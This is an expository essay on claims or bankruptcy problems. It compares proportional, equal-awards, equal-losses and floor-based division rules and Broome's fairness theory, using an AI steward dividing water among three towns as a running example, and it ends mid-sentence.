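# How an AI Should Divide Resources When Legitimate Claims Exceed Supply

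## The problem of dividing too little among valid claims

A claims problem arises when several parties hold valid claims on a divisible resource that is too small to meet them all. Economists also call it a bankruptcy problem, after the most familiar case, in which a failed firm owes more than it has and a court decides how much each creditor gets. Since 1982 economists and mathematicians have studied these problems with exact definitions and proofs, and they now know a good deal about which methods of division have which properties.

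The theory assumes that someone divides the resource. In the textbook chapter *Fair Distribution*, Moulin calls this party a "benevolent dictator", such as the manager of a firm, the parents in a family or the judge in a lawsuit. In *Resolving Bankruptcy Claims*, Malkevitch (2005) describes a judge who has verified every claim and claimants who do not bargain with one another. An AI system can occupy the same position. Here, "steward" means a party that divides a resource on which it has no claim of its own.

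Suppose a public authority owes water to three towns every year: 100 units to Town A, 200 to Town B and 300 to Town C. Nobody disputes these entitlements. The authority has an AI steward divide the water each year. In a good year the reservoir holds 600 units and the steward only has to deliver what each town is owed, but this year the reservoir holds 200.

### The model

A claims problem consists of a set of claimants, a claim cᵢ for each claimant i, and a supply E (for "estate" or "endowment") that is less than the sum of the claims. Many authors also allow the limiting case where E equals the sum and there is nothing to decide. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) point out in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* that every rule meets every claim in full once the supply is sufficient, so the rules differ only in a shortage.

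A division gives each claimant an award xᵢ and must satisfy three conditions:

- xᵢ ≥ 0 for every claimant;
- xᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every claimant;
- the awards add up to E.

An example from Malkevitch shows why the first two are there. A judge has $210 to divide between claims of $300 and $60. An even split gives each claimant $105, which is $45 more than the second one claimed. Splitting the $150 shortage evenly would instead take $75 from each claim, so the second claimant would have to pay $15 of her own money to the first.

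A claimant's loss is the unmet part of the claim, cᵢ − xᵢ. The losses add up to the shortfall, which *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) calls the deficit. For the three towns, the deficit is 400 units, twice the amount in the reservoir.

When the shortage is mild, the three conditions guarantee some towns a minimum award. If the reservoir held 500 units, Towns A and B could take at most 300 between them, so the other 200 would have to go to Town C. By the same reasoning, Town B would be guaranteed 100 units and Town A none. The general formula is max{E − (sum of the others' claims), 0}, where E is the supply. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, calls this amount the claimant's "minimal right" and notes that every rule automatically awards at least this much. With 200 units, the minimal right is zero for every town, because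 any two of them could absorb the whole supply. Town A's award can be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, and those of B and C anywhere from 0 to 200.

A rule is a function that assigns exactly one division to every claims problem. The steward needs a rule, and not just three numbers for this year, because the reservoir may hold 350 units next year and the towns will want to know that the same reasoning applies. Moulin takes "reasonable" to mean "for a reason", and the axioms of the theory are formal statements of those reasons.

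The model leaves out each town's population, wealth, rainfall and water use, so a rule can depend only on the claims and the supply. It also takes the claims as given. Zumer and colleagues observe that almost all work on the subject does this, although real claimants have an obvious motive to ask for more than their due.

### Claims, wishes and benefits

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, follow the philosopher John Broome in treating a claim as a duty the distributor has toward the claimant. In their example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio and has 40 left. If Romeo gave Abram 30, Abram might be delighted, but 20 of it would fully satisfy his claim and the other 10 would be a gift. So if Town A would like 150 units this year to fill an ornamental lake, the steward still counts its claim as 100. Likewise, Town C keeps its claim to 300 in a year when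 it could manage on 250, much as a citizen keeps the right to vote whether or not she wants to use it (Moulin's example).

Wintein and Heilmann distinguish two kinds of claim. Anna has worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta three, and the project is worth 20. Each is owed only a part of the 20, which depends on how their claims compare, so Anna has no complaint if she gets 5. Romeo, by contrast, owes Abram the full 20 regardless of who else has a claim. If Abram gets 10, he has a complaint even if Romeo could do no better. The towns are in Abram's position. Any division of 200 units leaves at least two of them with less than the authority owes them, and the most a rule can do is distribute the shortfall in a defensible way.

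Philosophers have disagreed about why the whole supply must be handed out. For Broome, fairness requires only that the distributor satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. By this standard, if Romeo gave Abram 5 and Benvolio 15 and kept the other 20, he would be just as fair as if he had given them 10 and 30. Broome does think that claims ought to be satisfied, but he treats this as a requirement of general morality rather than of fairness. Wintein and Heilmann, with several others, hold that wasting the remainder is itself unfair to the people with claims on it. Economists write the requirement into their definitions. On any of these views, the steward may not leave water in the reservoir while the towns are short.

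Two other problems resemble this one but have different answers. One is how to divide goods to which nobody has a prior right. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007) surveys work on this problem, in which a group owns some goods in common and its members have different preferences, and expressly leaves conflicting claims to a separate literature. The best-known test for dividing such common goods is "no-envy", which the economist Duncan Foley proposed in 1967: nobody should prefer another person's bundle to his own. If there is only one good and everyone wants more of it, only an equal split passes. With a supply of 450 units, each town would get 150, which is 50 more than Town A's entitlement, 50 less than B's and 150 less than C's. That might be fair if the three towns had simply found the reservoir, but it is hard to defend once the authority has made three different commitments.

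Claims problems also differ from maximising total benefit, which Moulin calls "sum-fitness". He illustrates it with a flute that four children want. One has few toys, one has cleaned and repaired the flute, one is the son of its owner, and one plays well. Under sum-fitness, the player gets it, since everybody enjoys the music. The owner's son relies on what Moulin calls an exogenous right, one that holds regardless of who would make the best use of the thing. The claims in a claims problem are rights of this kind. Suppose each unit of water grew twice as much grain around Town C as around Towns A and B. A steward that maximised the harvest would send all 200 units to C, whatever the authority had promised A and B. The claims model cannot be used for that calculation because it includes no information about harvests. Moulin equates each claimant's welfare with the share received, so every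 division of the 200 units gives the same total welfare, 200.

### Where such problems occur

The classic cases are insolvency and inheritance, since people sometimes leave more in their wills than they own. Moulin adds a pharmacist who has too little of a drug to fill every patient's prescription. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, mention quotas in fisheries and dairy farming, and the global carbon budget, where countries' projected emissions serve as claims. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Historical claims problems*, point to water during droughts, food rations in refugee camps and university budgets, all cases in which the same claimants return period after period.

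Taxation is the least obvious example on the list. If a government must raise 400 from three people with incomes of 100, 200 and 300, they have 200 left between them after tax. With each income treated as a claim and the remaining 200 as the supply, the arithmetic is the same as for the three towns. Each person's net income is her award, and her tax bill is her loss. The conditions on awards also carry over: nobody pays more than her income, and nobody ends up with more than she earned. Theorems about creditors therefore usually apply to taxpayers as well.

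The basic model requires a divisible resource. It does not cover places in a lifeboat, which are also scarce, because half a place is no use to anyone.

### How the formal study began

Judges and religious scholars had handled particular cases for centuries before anyone wrote down the general problem. Barry O'Neill did so in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, which he circulated as a Northwestern University discussion paper in November 1980 and published in 1982. Thomson dates the start of serious formal work to the published version. O'Neill collected historical disputes and the resolutions people proposed at the time, stated the problem mathematically, and analyzed it with both axioms and game theory.

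*Minimal Overlap Rules for Bankruptcy* (Hendrickx, Borm and colleagues, 2005) describes the case at the start of O'Neill's paper, in which four heirs claim 30, 40, 60 and 120 from an estate of 120. The twelfth-century scholar Ibn Ezra solved it by treating each claim as a claim on a definite part of the estate, with the smaller claims nested inside the larger. All four heirs claim the first 30 units, so each gets 7½. Three heirs claim the next 10 and get 3⅓ each. Two claim the next 20 and get 10 each, and the last 60 go to the only heir who claims them. The heirs' totals are 7½, 10⅚, 20⅚ and 80⅚.

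Under this method, the steward reduces Town C's claim to 200 units, which is all the reservoir holds. All three towns split the first 100 units equally, since they all claim them, and B and C split the other 100. Town A receives 33⅓ units, and B and C receive 83⅓ each.

Ibn Ezra's method leaves part of the supply unassigned when the supply exceeds the largest claim. If the reservoir held 400 units, the nested claims would cover only the first 300. O'Neill solved this by allowing each claim to fall on any part of the supply. He arranged the claims so that the part claimed by exactly one claimant is as large as possible, then the part of the remainder claimed by exactly two, and so on, and divided each part equally among its claimants. With 400 units, all three towns claim the same 100 units, B alone claims another 100, and C alone claims the other 200. A therefore receives 33⅓ units, B receives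 133⅓, and C receives 233⅓.

O'Neill also proposed a quite different rule. Each claimant gets the average of what they would receive, over every possible order of arrival, if claimants came one at a time and took their full claims until the supply ran out. With 200 units in the reservoir, this again gives 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓, but the agreement is a coincidence, and the two rules give different results for the four heirs.

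All this assumes that valid claims can conflict. A common view is that two rights can never truly conflict, so if they seem to, one of them must be a mistake. O'Neill objects in a later paper, *Networks of Rights in Conflict*, that this view leads to extreme outcomes in which some parties get nothing. The example of the towns supports his objection. Suppose the authority decided that its promises could not all be genuine and declared Town C's entitlement void. Towns A and B would still have claims to 300 units of water with only 200 available, so the authority would have to cancel one of theirs as well. Two of the three towns would then have no right to any water, although the authority had recognised all three claims.

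The literature that followed is large. Thomson's textbook on it, *How to Divide When There Isn't Enough* (2019), runs to 504 pages.

### What nearly every rule respects

Few people would accept every division that meets the model's three conditions. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues begin their list of axioms with *equal treatment of equals*, which requires that xᵢ = xⱼ whenever cᵢ = cⱼ. Two towns that each claim 200 must receive the same amount.

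The three towns have three different claims, so equal treatment of equals puts no limit on what the steward may do this year. The steward could favour Town A simply because it is Town A. *Anonymity* rules that out by requiring that claimants who swap claims also swap awards, so a town with a claim of 100 gets the same treatment whichever town it is. Anonymity implies equal treatment of equals, because swapping two identical claims leaves the problem unchanged and so must leave the awards unchanged.

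*Order preservation* strengthens equal treatment in another direction. It has two halves. If cᵢ ≥ cⱼ, then xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, so a larger claim never brings a smaller award. And cᵢ − xᵢ ≥ cⱼ − xⱼ, so a larger claim never brings a smaller loss. The second half protects small claimants, who might otherwise bear most of the shortage so that a large one could come close to full payment. Some divisions of the 200 units show both halves at work:

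| Awards to A, B, C | Losses of A, B, C | Order preservation |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 300 | fails: C claims the most and receives the least |
| 0, 0, 200 | 100, 200, 100 | fails: B loses more than C |
| 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ | holds |
| 33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓ | 66⅔, 116⅔, 216⅔ | holds |
| 0, 50, 150 | 100, 150, 150 | holds |

Thomson reports that rules very generally satisfy order preservation. The exceptions are mostly priority rules, which pay claimants in a fixed order until the supply is gone. The first two rows of the table show what the towns would get if the steward served them in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. Priority is still common in law. Moulin notes, for example, that American bankruptcy law ranks creditors and puts shareholders last. But such a ranking needs a reason to treat one claim as stronger than another, and so far the towns' claims differ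 only in size.

The authority owes the three towns 600 units and has 200. Order preservation considerably narrows the possible awards. Town A can receive at most 66⅔ units, down from 100, while Town B must receive between 33⅓ and 100, and Town C between 66⅔ and 150. These ranges are still wide enough that Town A might get two thirds of its claim or nothing, and the steward could defend either result as even-handed. The steward therefore still needs grounds for choosing one division within these limits.

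## Equal shares, equal losses and equal proportions

Most of the literature on claims problems focuses on three rules, each of which equalizes a different quantity. The proportional rule gives every claimant the same fraction of their claim. The equal-awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claimed. The equal-losses rule leaves everyone short by the same amount, except that nobody's award falls below zero. Thomson traces the proportional rule to Aristotle and the other two to Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish jurist. All three preserve order, so the steward has no reason to reject any of them under the conditions discussed so far.

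### The three procedures

Under the proportional rule, a claimant's award is xᵢ = λcᵢ, where λ is the supply divided by the sum of the claims. With 200 units in the reservoir, λ is 200/600, or one third, and the towns receive 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100 units. With 400 units, λ is two thirds and every award doubles.

The equal-awards rule, which economists call "constrained equal awards" or CEA, has the formula xᵢ = min{cᵢ, λ}. Here λ is an amount of water, set so that the awards add up to the supply. The steward can find it in steps:

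1. Divide the supply equally among the towns.
2. If a town's share is larger than its claim, pay that claim in full and set the town aside.
3. Divide what remains equally among the other towns, and repeat until no share exceeds a claim.

With 200 units, an equal split gives each town 66⅔, which is less than any of the claims, so the split needs no adjustment. With 400 units, an equal split would give each town 133⅓, which is 33⅓ more than Town A is owed. The steward therefore gives Town A its 100 units and divides the remaining 300 equally between B and C, who get 150 each.

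Maimonides worked through the same procedure with the same three numbers. In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Creditor and Debtor*, an online translation of part of his legal code, a debtor owes 100, 200 and 300 zuz to three creditors. If he has 300 zuz or less, the creditors split it equally. If he has more, they first split 300 equally, then the creditor owed 100 withdraws and the other two divide the rest.

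The equal-losses rule ("constrained equal losses", or CEL) has the formula xᵢ = max{cᵢ − λ, 0}, where λ is now the common loss. The steward follows the same steps as before but divides the shortfall instead of the supply. With 400 units in the reservoir, the towns are 200 short, and each loses 66⅔. With 200 units, they are 400 short, and an equal split would take 133⅓ from each. Town A claimed only 100, so it gets nothing, and Towns B and C split the other 300 of the shortfall equally. That leaves B with 50 units and C with 150.

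| Rule | Awards to A, B, C with 200 units | Awards to A, B, C with 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 |
| Equal awards | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 100, 150, 150 |
| Equal losses | 0, 50, 150 | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ |

The choice of rule matters most to Town A, whose claim is the smallest. Suppose the reservoir holds 300 units, half of what the authority owes. The equal-awards rule gives each town 100 units, which meets A's claim in full. The equal-losses rule cuts each claim by 100 units, which leaves A with nothing. The proportional rule gives A 50 units. Town B receives 100 units under all three rules, so the choice doesn't affect it.

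### Dividing the water or dividing the shortage

In the table, the equal-losses rule divides a shortage the same way the equal-awards rule divides a supply of the same size. With 200 units to hand out, equal awards gives each town 66⅔. With 400 units, the towns are 200 short, and equal losses takes 66⅔ from each town's claim. Similarly, equal awards divides a supply of 400 into 100, 150 and 150, which are also the towns' losses under the equal-losses rule when the shortage is 400.

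Economists call two rules *dual* when a steward can get the awards of one by using the other to divide the shortfall and subtracting the results from the claims. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* gives a short proof that equal awards and equal losses are dual. Under equal losses, a claimant receives max{cᵢ − λ, 0} and so loses cᵢ − max{cᵢ − λ, 0}, which equals min{cᵢ, λ}. This is the equal-awards formula, and the losses add up to the shortfall just as awards add up to the supply.

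The proportional rule is its own dual. With 200 units of water, the shortfall is 400 units, and the towns lose 66⅔, 133⅓ and 200, which is what the rule would award them from a supply of 400. Thomson lists a few other self-dual rules, including the Talmud rule and O'Neill's average over orders of arrival. When the supply is half of the total claims, any self-dual rule must give every claimant half of its claim, because the supply equals the shortfall and each claimant's award must therefore equal its loss.

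Duality matters to anyone who writes instructions for a steward. "Share the 200 units equally" and "share the 400-unit cut equally" both sound like requests for equal treatment, but the first gives Town A 66⅔ units and the second gives it none. If the authority had said "proportionally" instead, the two instructions would have meant the same thing. Gallice (2018), in *Bankruptcy Problems with Reference-Dependent Preferences*, notes that the shortfall is the more natural thing to divide when the problem is how to levy a tax. With water, either description seems natural, and under a self-dual rule the authority doesn't have to choose between them.

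### Which rule is the most equal

Economists usually compare the inequality of two distributions by the Lorenz criterion, which they also use for incomes. The awards in each division are listed from smallest to largest. One division *Lorenz dominates* another with the same total if its smallest award is at least as large, its two smallest awards together are at least as large, and so on up the list. With 200 units, the comparison looks like this:

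| Rule | Smallest award | Two smallest awards together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 66⅔ | 133⅓ | 200 |
| Proportional | 33⅓ | 100 | 200 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 200 |

Equal awards divides resources more equally than the proportional rule, which in turn divides them more equally than equal losses. Bosmans and Lauwers (2007) proved in *Lorenz comparisons of nine rules for the adjudication of conflicting claims* that this ranking, based on Lorenz dominance, holds for every claims problem. Of the nine rules, equal awards was the most equal and equal losses the least, and both results extend to other rules. Equal awards Lorenz-dominates every rule under which a larger claim never brings a smaller award. Equal losses is Lorenz-dominated by every rule under which a larger claim never brings a smaller award or a smaller loss.

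To see why the result holds for equal awards, suppose the reservoir holds 400 units and another rule gives Towns A and B more than the 250 they get together under equal awards. Town A can take at most 100, so B must get more than 150. Town C has a larger claim than B and must get at least as much, so C also gets more than 150. The three awards would then total more than the 400 units available. The result for equal losses follows by duality, because replacing two rules by their duals reverses their Lorenz ranking.

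The division 0, 50 and 150 ranks as the least equal only if both halves of order preservation are required. A steward who gave all 200 units to Town C would divide them less equally, but would violate the half that concerns losses.

Bosmans and Lauwers show that neither the proportional rule nor O'Neill's average over orders of arrival always gives the more equal division. When the towns share 200 units, O'Neill's rule gives 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓, which is more equal than the proportional 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100. When they share 400 units, it gives 66⅔, 116⅔ and 216⅔, which is less equal than the proportional 66⅔, 133⅓ and 200.

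The ranking compares how equal the awards are, so it is not a ranking of fairness, even for someone who cares only about equality. If the steward compares losses instead, the order reverses. With 200 units, the towns lose 100, 150 and 150 under equal losses but 33⅓, 133⅓ and 233⅓ under equal awards. An egalitarian still has to decide whether the towns should be equal in what they receive or in what they lose.

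The three rules are also points on a continuous scale. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* describes a family of rules with a single adjustable number θ. For any θ other than zero, the awards satisfy

e^(θxᵢ) − 1 = λ(e^(θcᵢ) − 1),

where λ is again whatever makes the awards add up to the supply. As θ approaches zero, the formula turns into the proportional rule. Very large negative values bring it close to equal awards and very large positive values bring it close to equal losses. A rule with a smaller θ always Lorenz dominates one with a larger θ. With 200 units of water, θ = −0.01 gives the towns about 46.6, 71.3 and 82.1 units, while θ = 0.01 gives them about 19.4, 58.7 and 121.9. The steward could therefore stop almost anywhere between the extremes. The proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules are, however, the only members of the family for which doubling all the claims and the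 supply always doubles all the awards.

### The case for proportions

The proportional rule is neutral between large and small claims. The authority owes 600 units and can deliver 200, so each town receives a third of what it is owed. If we see the debt as 600 separate, equally binding promises, there is no reason to honour Town A's promises at a higher rate than Town C's. Bosmans and Lauwers call the proportional rule the one most commonly used in practice.

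The proportional rule is also easy to check, because Town A can work out its award from its own claim, the total of all claims and the supply. Under the other two rules, it would need the whole list of claims. If B claimed 50 units and C claimed 450, the total would still be 600. With 200 units available, the proportional rule would still give A 33⅓, but equal awards would give it 75 instead of 66⅔, because B's small claim would leave more for the other two.

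The proportional rule looks worst when the claims are very unequal and one exceeds the entire supply. If the authority had promised Town C 3,000 units instead of 300, the rule would divide the reservoir's 200 units into about 182 for C, 12 for B and 6 for A. Most of C's claim is for water that does not exist this year, yet it reduces A's award from 33⅓ units to about 6.

Thomson's survey includes a minimum standard that addresses this worry. With n claimants, each should receive at least 1/n of its claim or 1/n of the supply, whichever is smaller. For Town A, the minimum is 33⅓ units whenever the reservoir holds at least 100. The proportional rule gives A exactly this minimum when the supply is 200 units, and less when the supply is smaller. Equal awards always meets the standard, but equal losses can fail it.

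### The case for equal awards

Equal awards protects small claimants. If a claim is small enough relative to the supply, its owner receives all of it, however large the other claims are. Town A receives its full claim once the reservoir holds 300 units, and would do so even if Town C claimed 3,000. This is attractive if the first units of water matter most, but an AI cannot tell from the claims alone whether they do.

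Gallice offers a different argument, based on how satisfied claimants feel. Following prospect theory, he assumes that people judge an outcome partly by comparing it with a reference point. In his model, losses hurt more than equally large gains please, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. If claimants expect nothing, every unit counts as a gain, and the equal-awards rule produces the highest total welfare. He finds that it often does better than the other standard rules under other expectations too.

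The argument supports equal awards less than it seems to. If the towns take their full claims as the reference point, Gallice's assumptions favour concentrating the losses, because further losses matter less to a town that is already badly disappointed. Meeting the smallest claims first then maximises total welfare. With 200 units, Towns A and B would get 100 each and C would get nothing. That division violates order preservation, and Gallice presents it as a conflict between welfare and equity. An authority that accepts this reasoning is trying to minimise disappointment rather than decide what it owes each town.

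The more direct objection is that equal awards can ignore large differences in entitlement. With 200 units, Town C receives 22 per cent of its claim and Town A receives 67 per cent. C would get the same 66⅔ units if the authority had promised it only 100. If the claims reflected population, with three times as many people in C as in A, each resident of A would get three times as much water as each resident of C. The division is therefore equal only if equality is owed to the towns rather than to their residents.

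The difficulty is sharper when the shortage is mild. If the reservoir held 590 units, equal awards would meet A's and B's claims in full and give C 290. C would bear the entire shortage until the supply fell below 500 units.

### The case for equal losses

With 590 units, the equal-losses rule takes 3⅓ from each town. This seems a natural way to share a small loss among parties with equally good claims, especially if the towns can buy replacement water at a fixed price per unit, because each would then pay the same amount. The rule reflects an ideal of equal sacrifice, in which everyone gives up the same amount because nobody is to blame for the drought.

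Equal sacrifice has more than one meaning. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* builds on work by the economist Young, who in 1988 studied rules that equalise u(cᵢ) − u(xᵢ), where cᵢ is a claimant's claim, xᵢ is their award, and u measures what an amount is worth to them. If every unit counts the same, the sacrifice is the number of units lost, and the result is equal losses wherever all awards are positive. If u is the logarithm, a fall from 300 units to 100 is the same sacrifice as a fall from 100 to 33⅓, and the result is the proportional rule. Someone who argues from equal sacrifice to equal losses therefore also has to show that a unit lost by a small town matters no more than a unit lost by a large one.

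That argument is hard to sustain in a severe shortage. Under equal losses, Town A receives nothing unless the reservoir holds more than 300 units. If it holds 100 or less, B also receives nothing and C takes everything. The smallest claimant can receive nothing even in a moderate shortage. In one of Bosmans and Lauwers' examples, the claims are 500, 2,000 and 3,500, and the supply is 4,500, three quarters of the total claimed. Each claimant loses 500, so the awards are 0, 1,500 and 3,000.

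This looks harsher in the tax version of the problem. Of the three taxpayers with incomes of 100, 200 and 300, the poorest loses their whole income under equal losses, while the other two pay 150 each. Few people would say the three had made the same sacrifice.

These extreme cases mirror each other, as duality implies. Equal awards puts all of a small shortage on the largest claimant, and equal losses gives all of a small supply to the largest claimant. The proportional rule does neither, which is much of its appeal as a compromise, but it guarantees small claimants only a fixed fraction of the supply, which may be very small.

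### Adding a floor

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a fix for that weakness. Each claimant first receives a fixed amount L, or the full claim if that is smaller, and then a share of the remaining supply in proportion to the unmet part of their claim. They note that the English Premier League splits its broadcasting income similarly, with an equal share for every club and further payments for success.

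Suppose the authority sets L at 40 units. Each town first gets 40 of the 200 units in the reservoir, which leaves 80 to divide among unmet claims of 60, 160 and 260. These total 480, so each town receives a sixth of what it is still owed. The final awards are 50, 66⅔ and 83⅓. Compared with the proportional division, Town A gains 16⅔ units and Town C loses the same amount.

This rule is the same as the proportional rule when L is zero, and the same as equal awards when L is as high as the supply allows. With only 100 units in the reservoir, for example, a floor of 40 would require 120, so the floor drops to 33⅓ and every town gets the same amount. The floor matters much less when water is plentiful. With 590 units, the towns would lose 1¼, 3⅓ and about 5.4 units, so Town C would not bear the small shortage alone.

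Someone still has to choose L, because the claims and the supply do not determine it. The authority might set L at the amount of water a town needs for drinking and sanitation, but it would first need to know what the water is for.

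## What gives a claim its weight

Suppose the authority learns what the water is for. The people of Town A drink all of their 100 units and have no other source, while Towns B and C have wells and use the reservoir for irrigation. The claims are still 100, 200 and 300, so a rule that depends only on these numbers divides the 200 units as before. Many people would now want the steward to give Town A a larger share, and in surveys, support for proportional division weakens when need is a factor. The steward then needs an account of why one valid claim should weigh more than another. Philosophers usually start from the one in John Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness".

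### Broome's theory

The theory comes down to five premises:

1. Some of the reasons for giving a person a good are claims, meaning duties that the distributor owes to that person.
2. Fairness concerns only claims, and only how well the distributor satisfies each one compared with the others.
3. Equally strong claims require equal satisfaction.
4. Claims of different strength require satisfaction in proportion to their strength.
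5. The distributor also ought to satisfy claims as such, but this duty belongs to morality in general and not to fairness.

Not every good reason to give someone a resource is a claim. If a unit of water grows more grain around Town C than around Town A, that is a reason to send it to C, but it doesn't mean anyone owes C the water. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller explains that Broome leaves the sources of claims open and mentions needs, property rights, a right to life and debts of gratitude as possibilities. Need alone is not enough to create a claim. A cook who needs an onion may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but not on the rest of the street.

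It can also be unclear what a claim is a claim to. Piller's example is a scarce life-saving treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient's claim is stronger than an old one's, but if they only have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. The steward faces the same question. The wells in B and C matter a great deal if the authority owes each town enough water to live on, but they are irrelevant if it owes each town a quantity of water. Broome's theory applies only after somebody has settled what the claims are to.

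Broome thinks that adding up claims like ordinary reasons, and choosing the option with the larger total, would ignore the fact that people are separate. If a distributor can satisfy either one person's claim or the equal claims of two others, Broome considers both choices unfair because both treat equal claims unequally. A doctor in that position should still treat somebody, because the benefit outweighs the unfairness. According to Broome, other values often outweigh fairness in this way.

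Premise 3 does not prove premise 4, as Piller admits. Someone could accept equal treatment for equal claims and still hold that whenever two claims differ in strength, the distributor should satisfy only the stronger one. Piller finds this unfair. If one of two partners contributed somewhat more to a joint product, she should get a larger share, but not all of it.

### Strength and amount

Premise 4 mentions only the strength of a claim, but a claim also has an amount, and Wintein and Heilmann argue that much of the philosophical literature has conflated the two. The amount is what it would take to satisfy the claim completely. The strength is the weight of the distributor's reason for satisfying it, relative to the reasons for satisfying the other claims. Romeo's debts of 20 and 60 differ in amount but are equally strong, since he has just as much reason to repay one friend as the other.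 Anna worked one day a week on a project worth 20, and Beta worked three. Both claims have an amount of 20, but Beta's is three times as strong.

Someone can confuse the strength of a claim with its amount and still reach the right division. Wintein and Heilmann quote the philosopher David Morrow, who gives Benvolio 30 of Romeo's last 40 because Benvolio's claim is "three times as strong" as Abram's. The division is correct, but it follows from the amounts claimed. A steward who treated Town C's claim as both three times as large as A's and three times as strong would count the same fact twice. If the steward also treated B's claim as twice as strong as A's, Towns A, B and C would get about 14, 57 and 129 units.

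Let sᵢ be the strength of a claim, and measure its satisfaction by the fraction the claimant receives, xᵢ/cᵢ. Premise 4 then requires xᵢ/cᵢ = k·sᵢ for some number k, or equivalently

xᵢ = k·sᵢ·cᵢ.

If all the claims are equally strong, every town receives the same fraction of its claim. When the steward hands out the whole supply, this is the proportional rule, and the towns receive 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100 units. If need makes Town A's claim twice as strong as the others, the steward divides the 200 units in the ratio 200 : 200 : 300. Towns A and B then get about 57.1 units each and C gets 85.7, which is about 57 per cent of A's claim and 29 per cent of each of the others.

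The amount of a claim also caps the award, and Wintein and Heilmann show that this can change the division. Anton sells pizzas for 10 and Bernard sells ice creams for 6. They offer a joint ticket for 14, and Anton sells twice as many of the tickets as Bernard. If both men have claims to the whole 14, with strengths that reflect their prices and sales, Anton gets 10.77 and Bernard gets 3.23, so Anton earns more on a discounted pizza than on a full-price one. If their claims are instead to their usual prices of 10 and 6, with Anton's twice as strong, Anton gets his full 10 and Bernard gets the remaining 4. The facts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the claims are described.

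### Whether equal treatment means equal fractions

Measuring satisfaction as a fraction of the claim is natural for debts, but it is an extra assumption in the derivation of the proportional rule. If two equally strong claims count as equally satisfied when their holders receive the same amount, the result is equal awards. If they count as equally satisfied when their holders fall short by the same amount, the result is equal losses. Broome himself said he did not want "proportion" taken too precisely.

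The philosopher Benjamin Curtis (2014) argued that a fair distributor does as much as she can to satisfy each claim while treating every claim equally, and that the proportional rule follows from this principle. Heilmann and Wintein reply in *How to be fairer* (2015) that it does not follow. The rules of equal awards and equal losses also use up the whole supply, and a defender of either can say that it treats every claim equally.

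Heilmann and Wintein then try to defend Curtis with axioms from the economic literature. Young proved in 1988 that the proportional rule is the only one that uses the whole supply, treats equal claims equally, is self-dual (it divides awards and losses in the same way), and satisfies composition. Composition means that dividing part of the supply now and the rest later, based on what is still outstanding, gives the same awards as dividing it all at once. Heilmann and Wintein can connect the first three properties to fairness, but not composition. Without composition, other rules also qualify, including O'Neill's average over orders of arrival.

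Another rule that qualifies is the *adjusted proportional* rule. It gives each claimant their minimal right first, cuts any remaining claim that exceeds the remaining supply down to that supply, and divides the rest in proportion. With 200 units, no town has a minimal right and C's claim shrinks to 200, so the awards are 40, 80 and 80. C claims more than B and arguably should receive more, so Heilmann and Wintein construct a hybrid that switches to the ordinary proportional rule whenever the adjusted one would produce equal awards for unequal claims. The hybrid passes every test so far, but it has the very odd result that one extra unit of water can reduce Town C's award by more than 19 units. With 200 units in the reservoir, the towns receive 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100. With 201, they receive about 40.1, 80.2 and 80.6.

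Heilmann and Wintein agree that the hybrid is ad hoc and that a continuity requirement would exclude it. They argue that Curtis cannot use that requirement, because his principle concerns fairness within a single problem, while continuity compares one problem with another. This restriction is easier to accept for a judge handling one bankruptcy than for a steward who faces the same three towns every year. Town C could reasonably complain that the hybrid does not take its claim seriously.

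Equal treatment, continuity and composition together do not single out the proportional rule, because equal awards and equal losses satisfy them too. The proportional rule differs from both in two of the properties mentioned, since it is self-dual and always gives a larger claim a larger award. Equal awards lacks the second property because it gives all three towns 66⅔ units when the supply is 200, and equal losses lacks it because it gives both A and B nothing when the supply is 100. But someone could reject both properties without thinking that any town's claim counts for less.

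Heilmann and Wintein think the proportional rule has an advantage when claims are duties, because the equal awards and equal losses rules redistribute between large and small claimants. They suggest that equal awards may fit better when the amounts claimed are what people need to survive, since that rule can lift everyone above a minimum. Equal losses may be more natural when the amounts are stakes in risky financial products.

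### Whether giving nothing can be fair

On Broome's theory, the steward could be perfectly fair to the towns by leaving all 200 units in the reservoir, since each town would receive the same percentage of its claim, zero. Brad Hooker finds this hard to believe. Someone who owes money to two people and burns it instead of repaying them has treated them equally, but surely not fairly.

Piller defends Broome with an example from his own profession. Suppose he grades student essays by throwing dice. All his students have a complaint, because he owes them a proper reading. If he then makes an exception and reads one essay carefully, and the grade is poor, that student has the further complaint that the others had a chance at a lucky throw and he did not. This second complaint depends entirely on comparison with the other students. Piller argues that we need a moral term for it, and that Broome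 is entitled to use "fairness". On this view, someone who burns the money still acts wrongly, because he ignores the duty in premise 5.

Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary, since both sides tell the steward to release the water. It has practical consequences when exact proportionality would leave some water unused. Suppose Town A's claim is twice as strong as B's or C's and the reservoir holds 400 units. A's weighted share would be 114 units, but A can receive only the 100 it claims. To keep A's satisfaction exactly twice that of B and C, the steward would have to give B 100 units and C 150, leaving 50 unused.

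Wintein and Heilmann consider it absurd to withhold what a distributor owes one person in order to keep a ratio correct. They treat fairness as having an absolute side, which requires satisfying claims as far as possible, and a comparative side, which requires proportion, and they give the absolute side priority. Their *absolute priority rule* pays A in full and divides the other 300 units between B and C by the usual formula, which gives them 120 and 180. In general,

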